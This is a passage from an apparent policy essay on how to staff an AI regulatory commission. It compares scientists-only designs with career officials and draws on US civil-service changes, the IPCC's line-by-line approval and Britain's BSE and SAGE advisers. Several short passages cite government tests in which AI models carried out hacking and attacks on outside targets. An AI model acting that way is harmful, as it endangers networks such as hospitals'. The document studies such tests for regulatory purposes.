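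American courts see a real change when scientists go from advising to issuing binding recommendations, even though appointment changes neither what they know nor whether they need votes, which are the things someone who wants scientists in charge cares about. In a February 2026 order in the vaccine case, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, Murphy (2026) quoted the Supreme Court's remark that the Preventive Services Task Force "ceased to be an advisory committee" once Congress let it issue binding recommendations. He wondered whether the vaccine committee had stopped being one too, but the following month he still applied the advisory committee law to it.

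A better objection is that judges also have binding power and are often appointed by politicians, yet few people call them policymakers when they apply a law someone else wrote. Scientists could do a similar job if parliament wrote an exact rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that attacked outsiders in more than 5% of runs on a named test. The commissioners would measure the percentage, and the law would determine whether the model could be released. However, companies might soon train their models to pass that test, and the commission would need a new one. Whoever chose the new test and its pass mark would be deciding how much risk people had to accept.

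So the argument succeeds against a commission with real discretion, but not against one that only certifies results. It undermines the hope that a scientists-only commission would keep politics out, because politicians would compete to choose the members, though it doesn't show that scientists would use discretion badly. A president could appoint scientists who think like Yann LeCun to get few restrictions, or scientists who think like Geoffrey Hinton to get many.

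### From a finding to an enforced rule

Suppose a government wants to act on AISI's findings about GPT-6 Astra by forbidding companies to test models with similar hacking abilities on computers connected to the internet. Whoever drafts the rule must decide whether a computer counts as connected if it has no web browser but fetches software updates from a company server that is online. The drafter must also define "similar hacking abilities" using a named test, a score and a fixed set of instructions. The instructions must be fixed because AISI found with Astra that adding one sentence can sharply reduce the number of attacks. Scientists should choose the test, but they need lawyers, who can be staff rather than commissioners, to turn it into a definition that a company can't easily get round and to find the law that permits the rule.

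The next step is consultation, in which an American agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone and answers the important ones before it issues the final version. A company might comment that it can't safely release a web-browsing model it has never tested online. An experienced official may know which complaints are real and which ones the industry makes about every rule. Commissioners should read her analysis, but she can write it without having a vote on the commission.

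The budget determines how well the commission can enforce the rule. Suppose a company would save $5 million by ignoring it and the fine is $20 million. A company that cares only about money will obey if the chance of being caught is more than 5/20, or 25%. If there are 40 test sites and the commission can afford to inspect eight a year, the chance is at most 20%, so breaking the rule pays. The commission needs more than ten inspections a year or a fine above $25 million. Legislatures normally control the budget and often the maximum fine. Sunstein raises the possibility of a law that makes AI companies fund their regulator, though he isn't sure about it.

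The inspectors must be able to recognise a hidden network connection, collect evidence that a court will accept, and return to check whether the company has fixed the fault. The commission can hire such people and have career officials who have run inspections elsewhere manage them, without giving either group a vote.

Classified information is harder to leave to staff. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign government has stolen a model but be unwilling to reveal how it found out. A commissioner without security clearance would have to rely on someone else's summary when voting. This is a reason to give commissioners clearance, but not to replace scientists with officials. Oppenheimer's committee advised on some of the country's most secret work. However, the government can withdraw a clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer's.

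Technical skill doesn't guarantee care with sensitive records. In early 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, gave 20 people associated with DOGE, President Trump's efficiency and modernisation programme, access to at least 14 of its systems. Some received administrator rights before finishing their security training, while career database administrators temporarily lost access, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*. In October 2026 a judge ruled that OPM had broken privacy law, although an internal investigation found no evidence that anyone had taken the plaintiffs' records out of the system. OPM's own officials had ignored its existing procedures, which were suitable, so employing people who know the rules helps only if their superiors follow their advice.

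Officials have their best claim to a seat when a rule depends on several departments. The defence ministry may want to exempt its own tests, the energy ministry may know which test sites share equipment with a power station, and diplomats may be negotiating a similar rule abroad. An official on the commission's staff can carry messages between departments, but only somebody with authority from the defence ministry can promise that it will comply. Sunstein's duty to consult would be enough if the commission could act alone after listening. If another department has to carry out part of the decision, particularly in an emergency, giving it a vote on that part is safer.

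The rule then has to survive in court. A judge will usually ask whether the agency had the power to act, followed the required steps and gave reasons, rather than re-examine the science. In the vaccine case, the court also blocked the government's decision to cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations. Medical Economics (2026) reports that laws tied the vaccination schedule to the committee's advice, so the agency's leaders couldn't change it on their own. Even a commission of excellent scientists could lose in the same way, by skipping a step that a government lawyer would have warned them about. Again, that lawyer can be on the commission's staff and doesn't have to be a member.

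Good records also matter because the people who wrote the rule will leave. If a third of the staff leave each year, and newcomers are no more likely to leave than anyone else, only about 20% of the original staff will remain after four years. If a tenth leave each year, about 66% will remain. An inspector in 2031 may need to know why the commission exempted a site in 2027, and she will find out much faster if the reason is on file or someone who remembers it still works there.

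Most of this work needs officials, but they rarely need a vote, so a scientists-only commission with a good permanent staff could do nearly all of it. The weakness is that commissioners can ignore their staff. If an inspector says a proposed rule is unenforceable, scientists who like it for technical reasons can pass it anyway.

### How well career officials perform

The case for relying on career officials assumes that they are good at this work. The American political scientist David Lewis tested part of that assumption in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007). The title refers to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace political patronage with hiring on merit.

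Lewis used grades that President George W. Bush's budget office had given federal programmes for their design, planning, management and results. After adjusting for other differences between the programmes, he found that those under bureau chiefs from the career civil service got systematically better grades than those under political appointees. Career chiefs also had more experience in the bureau and stayed longer, and both were associated with higher grades. The appointees were better educated and had more varied careers, but neither was related to performance.

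Presidents don't assign appointees at random, and may send them to programmes that are already in trouble or politically controversial, which would lower the grades through no fault of the appointees. The grades also depended on what the budget office regarded as good management, and career chiefs may simply have been better at filling in its forms. But a Republican president's budget office had no obvious reason to mark down his own appointees.

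Lewis compared officials with political appointees, not with scientists. But a professor who joins a commission for three years resembles those appointees in being highly educated, new to the agency and likely to leave soon. This suggests that a career manager should run the commission's staff, even if scientists hold all the votes. Lewis studied people who ran programmes, so his findings don't show that the professor would judge a model's dangers badly.

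### Scientists inside government

The British and American governments have already brought AI scientists into government. Britain's AISI, founded in 2023, is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Geoffrey Irving leads its science, while its director, Henry de Zoete, previously advised a prime minister on AI. The strict scientists-only rule would forbid this combination of technical and political experience.

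The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and increased its emphasis on American innovation. An election can therefore change the work of government scientists. An independent commission might be protected from such changes, but after *Slaughter* only an advisory or investigative one could rely on that protection in the United States.

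Being inside government didn't secure AISI's access to models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official justified it by saying "they're American companies".

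The administration had dropped its objection by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, and also credited a summit with King Charles III at which ministers talked to technology executives. AISI's scientists could explain why early testing was useful, but they needed a politician to regain access to the models. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, telling Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

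A scientists-only commission in London would have been just as dependent. Even if it had a statutory power to demand models, one government might have ordered a company to hand over a model while another asked it not to. Resolving that conflict is a job for diplomats and ministers.

### Pay, speed and caution

AI companies can offer good engineers far more than an ordinary civil service salary. Government recruitment can also involve a formal competition and a security check, during which the best candidate may accept another job. Both are objections to relying on officials, but they would also apply to a scientists-only commission with the same pay scales and hiring rules. If parliament exempted the commission from those requirements, it could exempt AISI or an ordinary regulator too.

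Some officials may also hope to work for the companies they regulate, but scientists on the commission would face the same temptation. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce the temptation but make recruitment harder, because a 30-year-old engineer may not want to give up her next career move in return for two years of public service.

A more specific complaint about officials is that they are too cautious. Everyone will know whom to blame if an official approves a model that later causes a disaster, but few people outside the company will notice if she delays a harmless one for six months. She therefore has a reason to ask for one more test, even when the public would be better off without it. Whether this is bad depends on how much worse a disaster would be than a delay, and on what the other people involved in the decision want. A minister who is too keen to approve models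 and an official who is too slow may correct each other's mistakes, or they may produce a long delay followed by a bad decision.

Caution can be dangerous in an emergency. Trump's AI task force told developers on 9 October that they must report security incidents, five days after he announced the task force. Normal American rulemaking, in which an agency takes public comments and replies to them, would have taken far longer. Sunstein would let his commission issue emergency rules and orders, probably with review by judges. That seems a better answer to slow procedures than removing the people who know those procedures.

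### Officials who can lose their jobs

Career officials are useful to a commission partly because they can tell a minister unwelcome facts without being sacked. In the United States, this is now less true of some senior officials. In February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management finalised a rule creating a category of posts called Schedule Policy/Career. The rule revived Schedule F, a plan from Trump's first term, and was due to take effect on 8 March, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees*. People in these posts are still career employees, but the government can dismiss them at will, and they lose the right to appeal.

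On 3 June Trump moved about 8,000 posts into the category. Until then, the president could dismiss only about 4,000 political appointees at will, so the order roughly tripled that number, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). The 8,000 posts are about 0.4% of a federal workforce of two million, and far fewer than the 50,000 OPM originally estimated, so most inspectors and records clerks would keep their protection.

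But the order covers many of the people who would matter most to an AI regulator. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*, officials at grade GS-15 (the top of the ordinary federal pay scale) or higher hold 97% of the posts, and they include regulation writers and lawyers who help set agency policy. FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* found that several posts involve cybersecurity or AI. An official who had to draft a rule that the White House disliked would know that she could lose her job over it.

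Scott Kupor, the head of OPM and a member of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, defends the change on grounds of accountability. He argues that because voters elect the president, senior officials who make policy should be willing to carry out his lawful instructions. He says that their politics won't matter and that there will be no loyalty tests. Kupor has a point, because an official who quietly stalls a policy she dislikes is overruling the voters. But if officials can be dismissed without a stated reason, it is hard to tell whether one was fired for obstructing a lawful order or for reporting an inconvenient test result.

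Courts have not always accepted the administration's assurances about political neutrality. The administration asked applicants for ordinary career jobs to write essays on how they would advance Trump's policies, and more than 70,000 job postings included the question. In September a judge blocked the question as probably unlawful, according to News' *US judge blocks Trump administrations loyalty question for job applicants* (2026). OPM maintained that the question was optional.

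Schedule Policy/Career was still in use in August, although unions and campaign groups had challenged it in court. A senior official had said in June that there were no plans to add more posts. But Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that the State Department was looking for more jobs to convert two months later. Wagner (2026) reported in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* that an analysis by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service found agencies had begun advertising jobs in the new category.

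These changes strengthen the argument against giving senior American officials votes on an AI commission, because a president could threaten to dismiss any who voted against the president's wishes. But scientists wouldn't have much of an advantage, because after *Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss members of a regulatory commission just as easily, whatever their profession.

It is uncertain how much protection other career staff will keep. Wagner reported in *Judge* (27 October 2026) that a federal judge, Jesse Furman, had found that the administration broke civil service law by dismissing employees solely on the basis of the president's constitutional powers. Furman warned that accepting the administration's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system. Higher courts may disagree, since the Congressional Research Service thinks the reasoning in *Slaughter*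 could also affect ordinary civil service tenure.

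## The IPCC and what government approval does to a scientific report

Ministers can influence a scientific body by choosing its members, dismissing them or withholding data. They have more direct influence over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), because delegates from 195 governments must agree on every sentence of the summaries that most readers rely on. Supporters of a scientists-only commission might want to avoid this, but the IPCC took over from a small group of experts on which no government had a seat, and that group achieved little.

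### The experts who came first

In October 1985 an international group of scientists met at Villach in Austria to discuss greenhouse gases. They attended as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and agreed that the first half of the 21st century could bring a larger rise in global temperature than any in human history. The United Nations Environment Programme, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the non-governmental International Council of Scientific Unions sponsored the meeting. In July 1986 they set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each chose two experts to sit on it.

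The six members had excellent credentials but little institutional support. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes a group with no budget, no agreed list of questions and no duty to report to governments or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. Bert Bolin, a member who later became the IPCC's first chairman, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". One observer compared the members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

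Another member, Gordon Goodman, persuaded a private foundation to pay for two workshops in late 1987, though many of his busy colleagues had little control over them. The participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. Agrawala objects that the science didn't support such general limits. He adds that scientists weren't qualified to decide how much climate change people should tolerate, because that was a value judgment. The advisory group last met in 1990, when the IPCC's first assessment overshadowed the workshops' published results.

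### Why governments wanted seats

The WMO's executive council called for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change in June 1987, a few months before the first workshop, so alarm at the workshops doesn't explain why governments took over.

The idea came largely from the United States, whose agencies disagreed about the problem. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a climate treaty but wanted governments to help settle the science first. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and action expensive. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report as a basis for a treaty because government officials hadn't prepared it. Agrawala suspects that professional rivalry played a part, since the department had its own assessment under way and had tried with little success to promote it at Villach. An intergovernmental panel offered each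 of them something, since officials would take part, the White House could put off action while the panel studied the problem, and the agencies that favoured a treaty would have a process that might lead to one.

Developing countries had a more respectable reason for wanting seats. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Origin and Design*, recount a conversation from the mid-1980s in which Bolin said that many countries, especially developing ones, didn't trust assessments that their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part in. Most of the experts at Villach had come from rich countries.

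The advisory group's failure is only weak evidence against a scientists-only design, because six people with no money and no clear task would probably have failed even if they had all been ministers. But the Energy Department would still have objected to a larger, better-funded group of scientists, because its members would not have been government officials.

The history of ozone policy is more encouraging for supporters of excluding governments. Scientists led the early ozone assessments fairly informally, and governments still signed a framework treaty in 1985. But several influential governments already wanted that treaty, and protecting the ozone layer didn't require them to rebuild their energy supply. Scientists working alone may be enough when powerful governments are already willing to act and the cost is modest. Neither condition clearly holds for AI, since governments disagree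 about whether to restrict frontier models, and restricting one can cost a company billions of dollars.

Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate treaty, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many officials about the problem and made them more ready to negotiate. This is the opinion of one well-placed participant, and we can't test whether a better advisory group in the 1980s would have had the same effect.

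### How scientists and governments divide the work

The IPCC assesses research and has no power to regulate. It can't order a country to close a coal-fired power station, and it isn't supposed to recommend closing one, because its reports are meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", as Resources, an environmental policy magazine, puts it. Of the four tasks involved in governing a risk, the IPCC does only the first, establishing the facts. Governments set limits on emissions through national laws and treaty negotiations.

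Governments also start each assessment by deciding whether to produce a report and when it should appear. They then approve an outline of the chapters and their main topics. Some have used this stage to keep subjects out. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) reports that oil-producing countries have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in outlines to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

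Next, governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The IPCC's bureau, whose members governments elect, picks from the nominees and tries to balance discipline, nationality and gender. A wide range of nationalities also helps later, because authors who know policymakers in their own countries can make approval easier, as Anthropology News points out.

The authors then write the report without delegates in the room. One assessment involved 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*. Even so, the 2007 assessment wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* lists this error among the reasons the IPCC later changed its procedures.

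Outside experts review the drafts, and governments comment on a later version. The authors learn from the governments' comments which sentences governments will dispute. Some authors tone those sentences down in advance, while others gather evidence to defend them.

The argument takes place at an approval session, which usually lasts a week. Authors sit on a podium while delegates go through the summary line by line. If a sentence causes a long dispute, the chair may send it to a contact group, a smaller meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Sometimes the people who disagree gather at the back of the hall instead. Delegates have agreed on a sentence when nobody asks to speak against it.

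The summary must be consistent with the full report, so authors can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence. They can also threaten to resign. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 assessment, recalls that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice before the authors said they would resign. The two sides agreed on a text the next day.

Authors can reject a false sentence, but they can't make the summary include a true one that a government refuses to accept. The rules allow a footnote recording the disagreement, but governments rarely like to be named in one, so delegates may agree to delete the sentence instead.

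With 195 governments, the process can work only if they rarely block sentences. Suppose each government had a 1% chance of blocking any given sentence, and that they acted independently. The sentence would survive with probability 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14%. If each government's chance were 0.1%, that would rise to about 82%. With only nine governments, the sentence would survive about 91% of the time even if each had a 1% chance of blocking it. Real governments act in blocs, so these figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that the number of members matters a great deal in any body that requires unanimity.

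Delegates don't edit the full report, which can run to more than a thousand pages, or the technical summary of about a hundred pages. They "accept" each as a whole. But Third World Resurgence reported that many delegations, all from developing countries, attached conditions to their acceptance in 2014.

### What approval changes

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the draft that governments received for comment with the final version for each of the eight summaries from the assessments completed in 2007 and 2014. Every summary got longer, by 17% to 53%. By a simple measure based on word and sentence length, half became easier to read and half became harder.

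Mach and colleagues then listed all 886 changes they found to the 2014 summary on the effects of climate change. The summary's authors had made 598 of these before the approval session, mostly in response to governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. Mach and colleagues gave each change up to two purposes. The table shows how common the main purposes were at each stage.

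| Purpose of change | Before the session | During the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis or balance | 12% | 17% |
| More complete examples | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |

Going by these figures, delegates mostly asked for a more useful document. A minister who reads that warming threatens crops will want to know which crops and where, and a delegate is more likely than a climate modeller to notice if the summary omits this.

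The study has two main weaknesses. First, its authors were examining their own work, since Christopher Field had co-chaired the group that produced the summary and Katharine Mach had helped edit it. Mach also classified the purposes herself, though a colleague checked them. Field has called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, so he was hardly a neutral judge of it. Second, counting changes doesn't measure how much they matter. A caveat that weakens an important finding still makes the text longer, and the harm from deleting one chart may outweigh the benefit of clarifying fifty sentences. Comparing drafts also can't detect anything the authors left out of the first one because they expected trouble.

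Mach and colleagues found large cuts where governments disagreed most. In the 2007 summary on the effects of climate change, authors and delegates deleted about 47 words for every 100 they added. The 2014 summary on how to limit climate change had the second-highest rate, at about 33 per 100.

### The Berlin session

Delegates met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014 to approve the summary on how to limit climate change. The draft grouped countries by income and showed how much each group had emitted. Industrialised countries had contributed the most since the industrial revolution, but their emissions had begun to level off, while those of upper-middle-income countries were rising quickly. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) explains that nobody liked this, because rich countries didn't want to be told that their history obliged them to do more, and emerging economies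 didn't want to be blamed for recent growth.

Negotiations for the Paris Agreement were due to finish the following year, and developing countries feared that a chart of income groups would help richer ones reopen the question of who should bear the burden of cutting emissions. David Victor, one of the report's lead authors, told Howard that Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among those that objected (*Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, 2014). With time running short, delegates removed the material. Mach and colleagues counted three figures and ten figure panels that were removed because they sorted emissions by region or income group.

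Governments also cut the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the work on it, spent two hours in a contact group on part of the text. He wrote afterwards that governments would agree only after removing everything that made any of them uncomfortable, which meant almost 75% of the words. He complained that the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. His figure seems about right, because Mach and colleagues found that the whole section shrank from 677 words to 233.

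In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles about the session, all by people who had worked on the report. Victor and two co-authors complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review. Victor told Howard that diplomats and scientists would ideally be more firmly separated, but he couldn't imagine governments agreeing to that.

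Navroz Dubash and two co-authors thought that more separation would make the summaries less influential. They wanted scientists and governments to talk earlier, and argued that government approval distinguished the IPCC's reports from other technical reports. Victor doubted that earlier talks would have helped, because almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts gave any sign of the coming fight over country data.

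The third article was by Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group responsible for the report, and Jan Minx, who ran its support staff. They compared scientists to mapmakers, who show the possible routes, and policymakers to navigators, who choose one. In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from his Potsdam research institute, PIK, Edenhofer denied that policymakers had taken over the summary. But he said the real difficulty was that facts and values are entangled, so a map of climate policy can't be entirely neutral.

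Edenhofer's point partly justifies the governments' objections to the country groups. Rich countries emitted the most per person, while developing countries accounted for most of the recent growth in total emissions. The choice of which fact to put in a chart affects who looks responsible, and scientists have no special authority to make that choice. The cuts to the section on cooperation are harder to defend, because part of the dispute concerned how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Governments that negotiated a treaty have a conflict of interest when they approve a judgment of its success. The American government would have the same kind of conflict if it had to approve a sentence about how often an American company's AI model attacked outside targets.

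The full report kept the material cut from the summary, and Victor's team published a version of the missing chart in *Science*. But that material lost the governments' endorsement, as well as readers who would never open a report of more than a thousand pages. In the philosophy magazine tpm (2014), an IPCC author called the technical summary the more reliable of the two summaries and regretted that its name puts people off. Stavins and Edenhofer later joined Chan, Carraro and colleagues (2016) in a paper that criticised the IPCC but still defended it as the most visible link between climate researchers and policymakers.

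Governments don't always win these arguments. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change* reports that the authors had heard rumours of the opposition and prepared for it. Delegates approved the passage last, and Mach and colleagues found that it had grown from 145 words to 275. The mood of a session also seems to matter. In 2014 one session approved a box on what counts as dangerous climate change and made it a third longer, while another deleted a box on the same subject.

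### What governments' approval is worth

A government that has approved a summary can't easily claim in treaty negotiations that it never accepted the findings. Campaign groups have also begun to use the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. This is the main benefit of approval, and a scientists-only commission would lack it.

Approval makes it embarrassing for a government to disown a finding but doesn't prevent it. In 2018 the IPCC approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The Trump administration didn't block it but stated for the record that approval didn't mean the United States endorsed all the findings. At the United Nations climate conference later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report. A delegate's approval also doesn't mean that politicians at home have understood the findings. The study of British parliamentarians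 found that they underestimated how urgently global emissions need to peak, although their government had approved summaries that covered this.

But governments can weaken a summary as well as cut it. De Pryck and Hulme describe the complaint that governments add caveats and vague terms until a statement is too general to be useful. They also point out that the language tends to avoid naming the companies, industries or countries responsible. An AI report with the same omissions would be of little use to a regulator, who would need to know whose model had failed.

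The process is also slow. A full IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The approval sessions take only a few weeks of that, and much of the rest is spent on writing and review, which a scientists-only body would also have to do. But governments also control the timetable, and they have used that control for political advantage in the current, seventh assessment.

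At repeated meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments failed to agree when the seventh assessment's main reports should appear. The European Union and many small island states wanted them by 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's next review of global progress. India, Saudi Arabia and others wanted a later date and argued that scientists in developing countries needed more time to contribute. That argument may be sincere, since those scientists often have less money and fewer staff. But a government that can't change a finding may be able to delay it until after the decision it was meant to inform. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations described the IPCC's approval procedures as increasingly difficult because climate change had become so politicised.

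### Where the comparison with AI fails

A delay of a year or two would do more damage in AI. GPT-5.5 never completed AISI's simulated supply-chain attack, but GPT-6 Astra, two models later, completed it repeatedly. IPCC authors usually need 18 months to two years just to write and revise their chapters, so they would probably still have been drafting a section on GPT-5.5 when Astra appeared. An AI panel could use the IPCC's procedure for questions that change slowly, such as how to design a fair test, but not for warnings about particular models. The UN's scientific panel on AI has chosen a different structure and reports every year.

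The IPCC also relies on published research. Researchers have measured carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and Antarctica since the late 1950s, and a government that doubts the figures can take its own measurements. But nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, but that there is still very little evidence about what people use the models for. If companies keep their most worrying test results private, delegates could spend a week approving a summary that reflects the published research accurately but leaves those results out.

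The politics of AI also differ from those of climate change. Almost every country burns fossil fuels, so a climate treaty needed support from rich and poor countries, and it made sense to give all of them a say in the summary. But only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI models. A rule enforced by both the United States and China would cover nearly all of those companies, even if other governments hadn't approved it. Other countries would still have a strong claim to be heard, because a model built in California can break into a hospital's network in Kenya. Under the IPCC's rules, however, the American and Chinese governments, which have the most reason to protect their own companies, could delete any sentence about those companies from the summary.

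Finally, climate scientists had much more agreement to build on. The theory of the greenhouse effect was over a century old when the IPCC began. The WMO had set up expert panels on climate change in 1974 and 1975, but Agrawala thinks the science was then too sketchy to interest policymakers. In his view, governments could not usefully have joined an assessment until after the 1985 Villach conference.

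AI research may not have reached that point yet. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" methods to model serious risks but doesn't define the phrase, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are. That lack of consensus would make line-by-line approval more dangerous for AI than it is for climate change. An IPCC author defends a sentence by pointing to a full report that her colleagues support. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ so widely that a delegate who wanted to delete a warning could probably find an author to agree with him.

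Bommasani would have researchers look for agreement first. He suggests that NeurIPS run trials that borrow from the IPCC's methods, such as open nominations for authors and fixed terms for degrees of uncertainty. This would come close to a scientists-only body for establishing facts, but it wouldn't be independent, because the conference, as he acknowledges, depends heavily on money from the AI industry. The IPCC's history gives some support to his order of work. Climate scientists reached a rough agreement at Villach three years before governments took their seats on the panel. But if governments demanded line-by-line approval of AI reports today, they would often be negotiating over questions that scientists hadn't settled.

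## National science advisers in Britain and the United States

A national science adviser deals with one government instead of 195. Ministers don't usually edit the adviser's report line by line, but they can quote the parts they like, ignore the rest or look for another adviser. British and American governments have treated committees of well-qualified scientists in all three ways.

### BSE and the Southwood Working Party

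In November 1986 British government vets identified a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which newspapers called mad cow disease. The Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for both helping farmers and keeping their food safe, so it had a conflict of interest in judging whether beef could harm people. In April 1988 the government asked four scientists, the Southwood Working Party, to advise on the risks to animals and humans. Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, chaired the group, and the other members were a virologist, a neurologist and a veterinary scientist. Officials acted as secretaries but weren't members. The group was therefore a scientists-only body, but it could only advise, and none of its members specialised in the family of diseases that includes BSE.

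Nobody could yet test whether people could catch BSE, because a human disease of this kind might take years or decades to appear. The members reasoned from scrapie, a similar disease in sheep. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for over two centuries without apparent harm, and cattle seemed to have caught BSE from feed containing the remains of infected sheep. In their report, published in February 1989, the members concluded that the risk to humans "appears remote", but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

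Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that the minister had already banned feeding the remains of cattle and sheep to other cattle and sheep from July 1988, without waiting for a recommendation. On the working party's advice, the government also began to destroy visibly sick cattle, but a cow can carry BSE for years before she looks ill. The working party wanted makers of baby food to leave out certain organs, yet it proposed no similar protection for older children and adults. In November 1989 the government banned brains, spinal cords and some other organs from all human food. Ministers and officials went further than the scientists had asked, and this probably saved lives. If the working party had had the final say, the ban might have come later or not at all.

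Even so, ministers often quoted the report as if it had proved beef safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people as variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

The word "remote" was also ambiguous. It could describe the chance that BSE would infect humans at all, which the working party was estimating, or the average resident's risk of dying from it. BSE did infect humans, but it killed 178 people in a population of about 58 million, or roughly one in 330,000, which many people would call remote. A minister who is told only that a risk is "remote" can't tell which meaning the adviser intends.

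Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led an inquiry into the government's handling of BSE, which reported in October 2000. According to extracts that a minister read to the House of Lords (Hansard, 2000), the government had sincerely believed the risk was remote and had been "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction". The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and said the public felt betrayed in 1996. It also found that people who believed the risk was tiny had enforced the precautions less rigorously. In 1995, for example, inspectors found slaughterhouses leaving pieces of spinal cord on carcasses.

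Phillips criticised the scientists too. He thought they should have considered precautions against cattle that were infected but looked healthy, and that they hadn't properly explained why babies needed protection that adults didn't. But he found that officials and ministers had treated a provisional opinion as certain for years after the scientists had gone back to their universities.

A second committee of scientists, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), became the main source of advice in 1990, and the government relied on it even more heavily. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003), a commentary on the inquiry, describes a letter in which SEAC's chairman, John Pattison, expressed "a high degree of confidence" that beef in the shops was safe. The inquiry thought that SEAC should have advised the government without appearing to support the beef market. It also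 found that two ministries had "virtually delegated" policy-making to the committee. The commentary concludes that expert committees should only give advice.

The events of March 1996 show why it was a problem that ministers wanted SEAC to choose the policy. SEAC recommended that specially licensed plants remove the bones from the meat of cattle over 30 months old. Ministers accepted this at once, but it didn't reassure shoppers or supermarkets, and within weeks the government banned meat from those cattle altogether. SEAC's members knew about infected tissue, but they had no special knowledge of what would persuade people to buy beef again or what a ban would cost farmers.

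Phillips also recommended that government departments keep enough experts of their own to understand and question a committee's advice. This recommendation favours scientists who are also permanent officials, and a scientists-only commission would exclude them.

### SAGE and Independent SAGE

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government took most of its scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a committee it convenes in a crisis. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Sir Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired it jointly. Both were scientists, but as civil servants neither could have been a voting member of a scientists-only commission. SAGE had no fixed membership. The chairs mainly invited university researchers, but officials also took part, and Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser,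 attended some of the early meetings.

Sir David King, chief scientific adviser from 2000 to 2007, objected to the secrecy of these meetings. In May 2020 he set up Independent SAGE, a group of about a dozen scientists who took no instructions from the government. A few of them also sat on SAGE's subcommittees. The two groups had similar expertise but very different relations with the government, which makes them a useful comparison.

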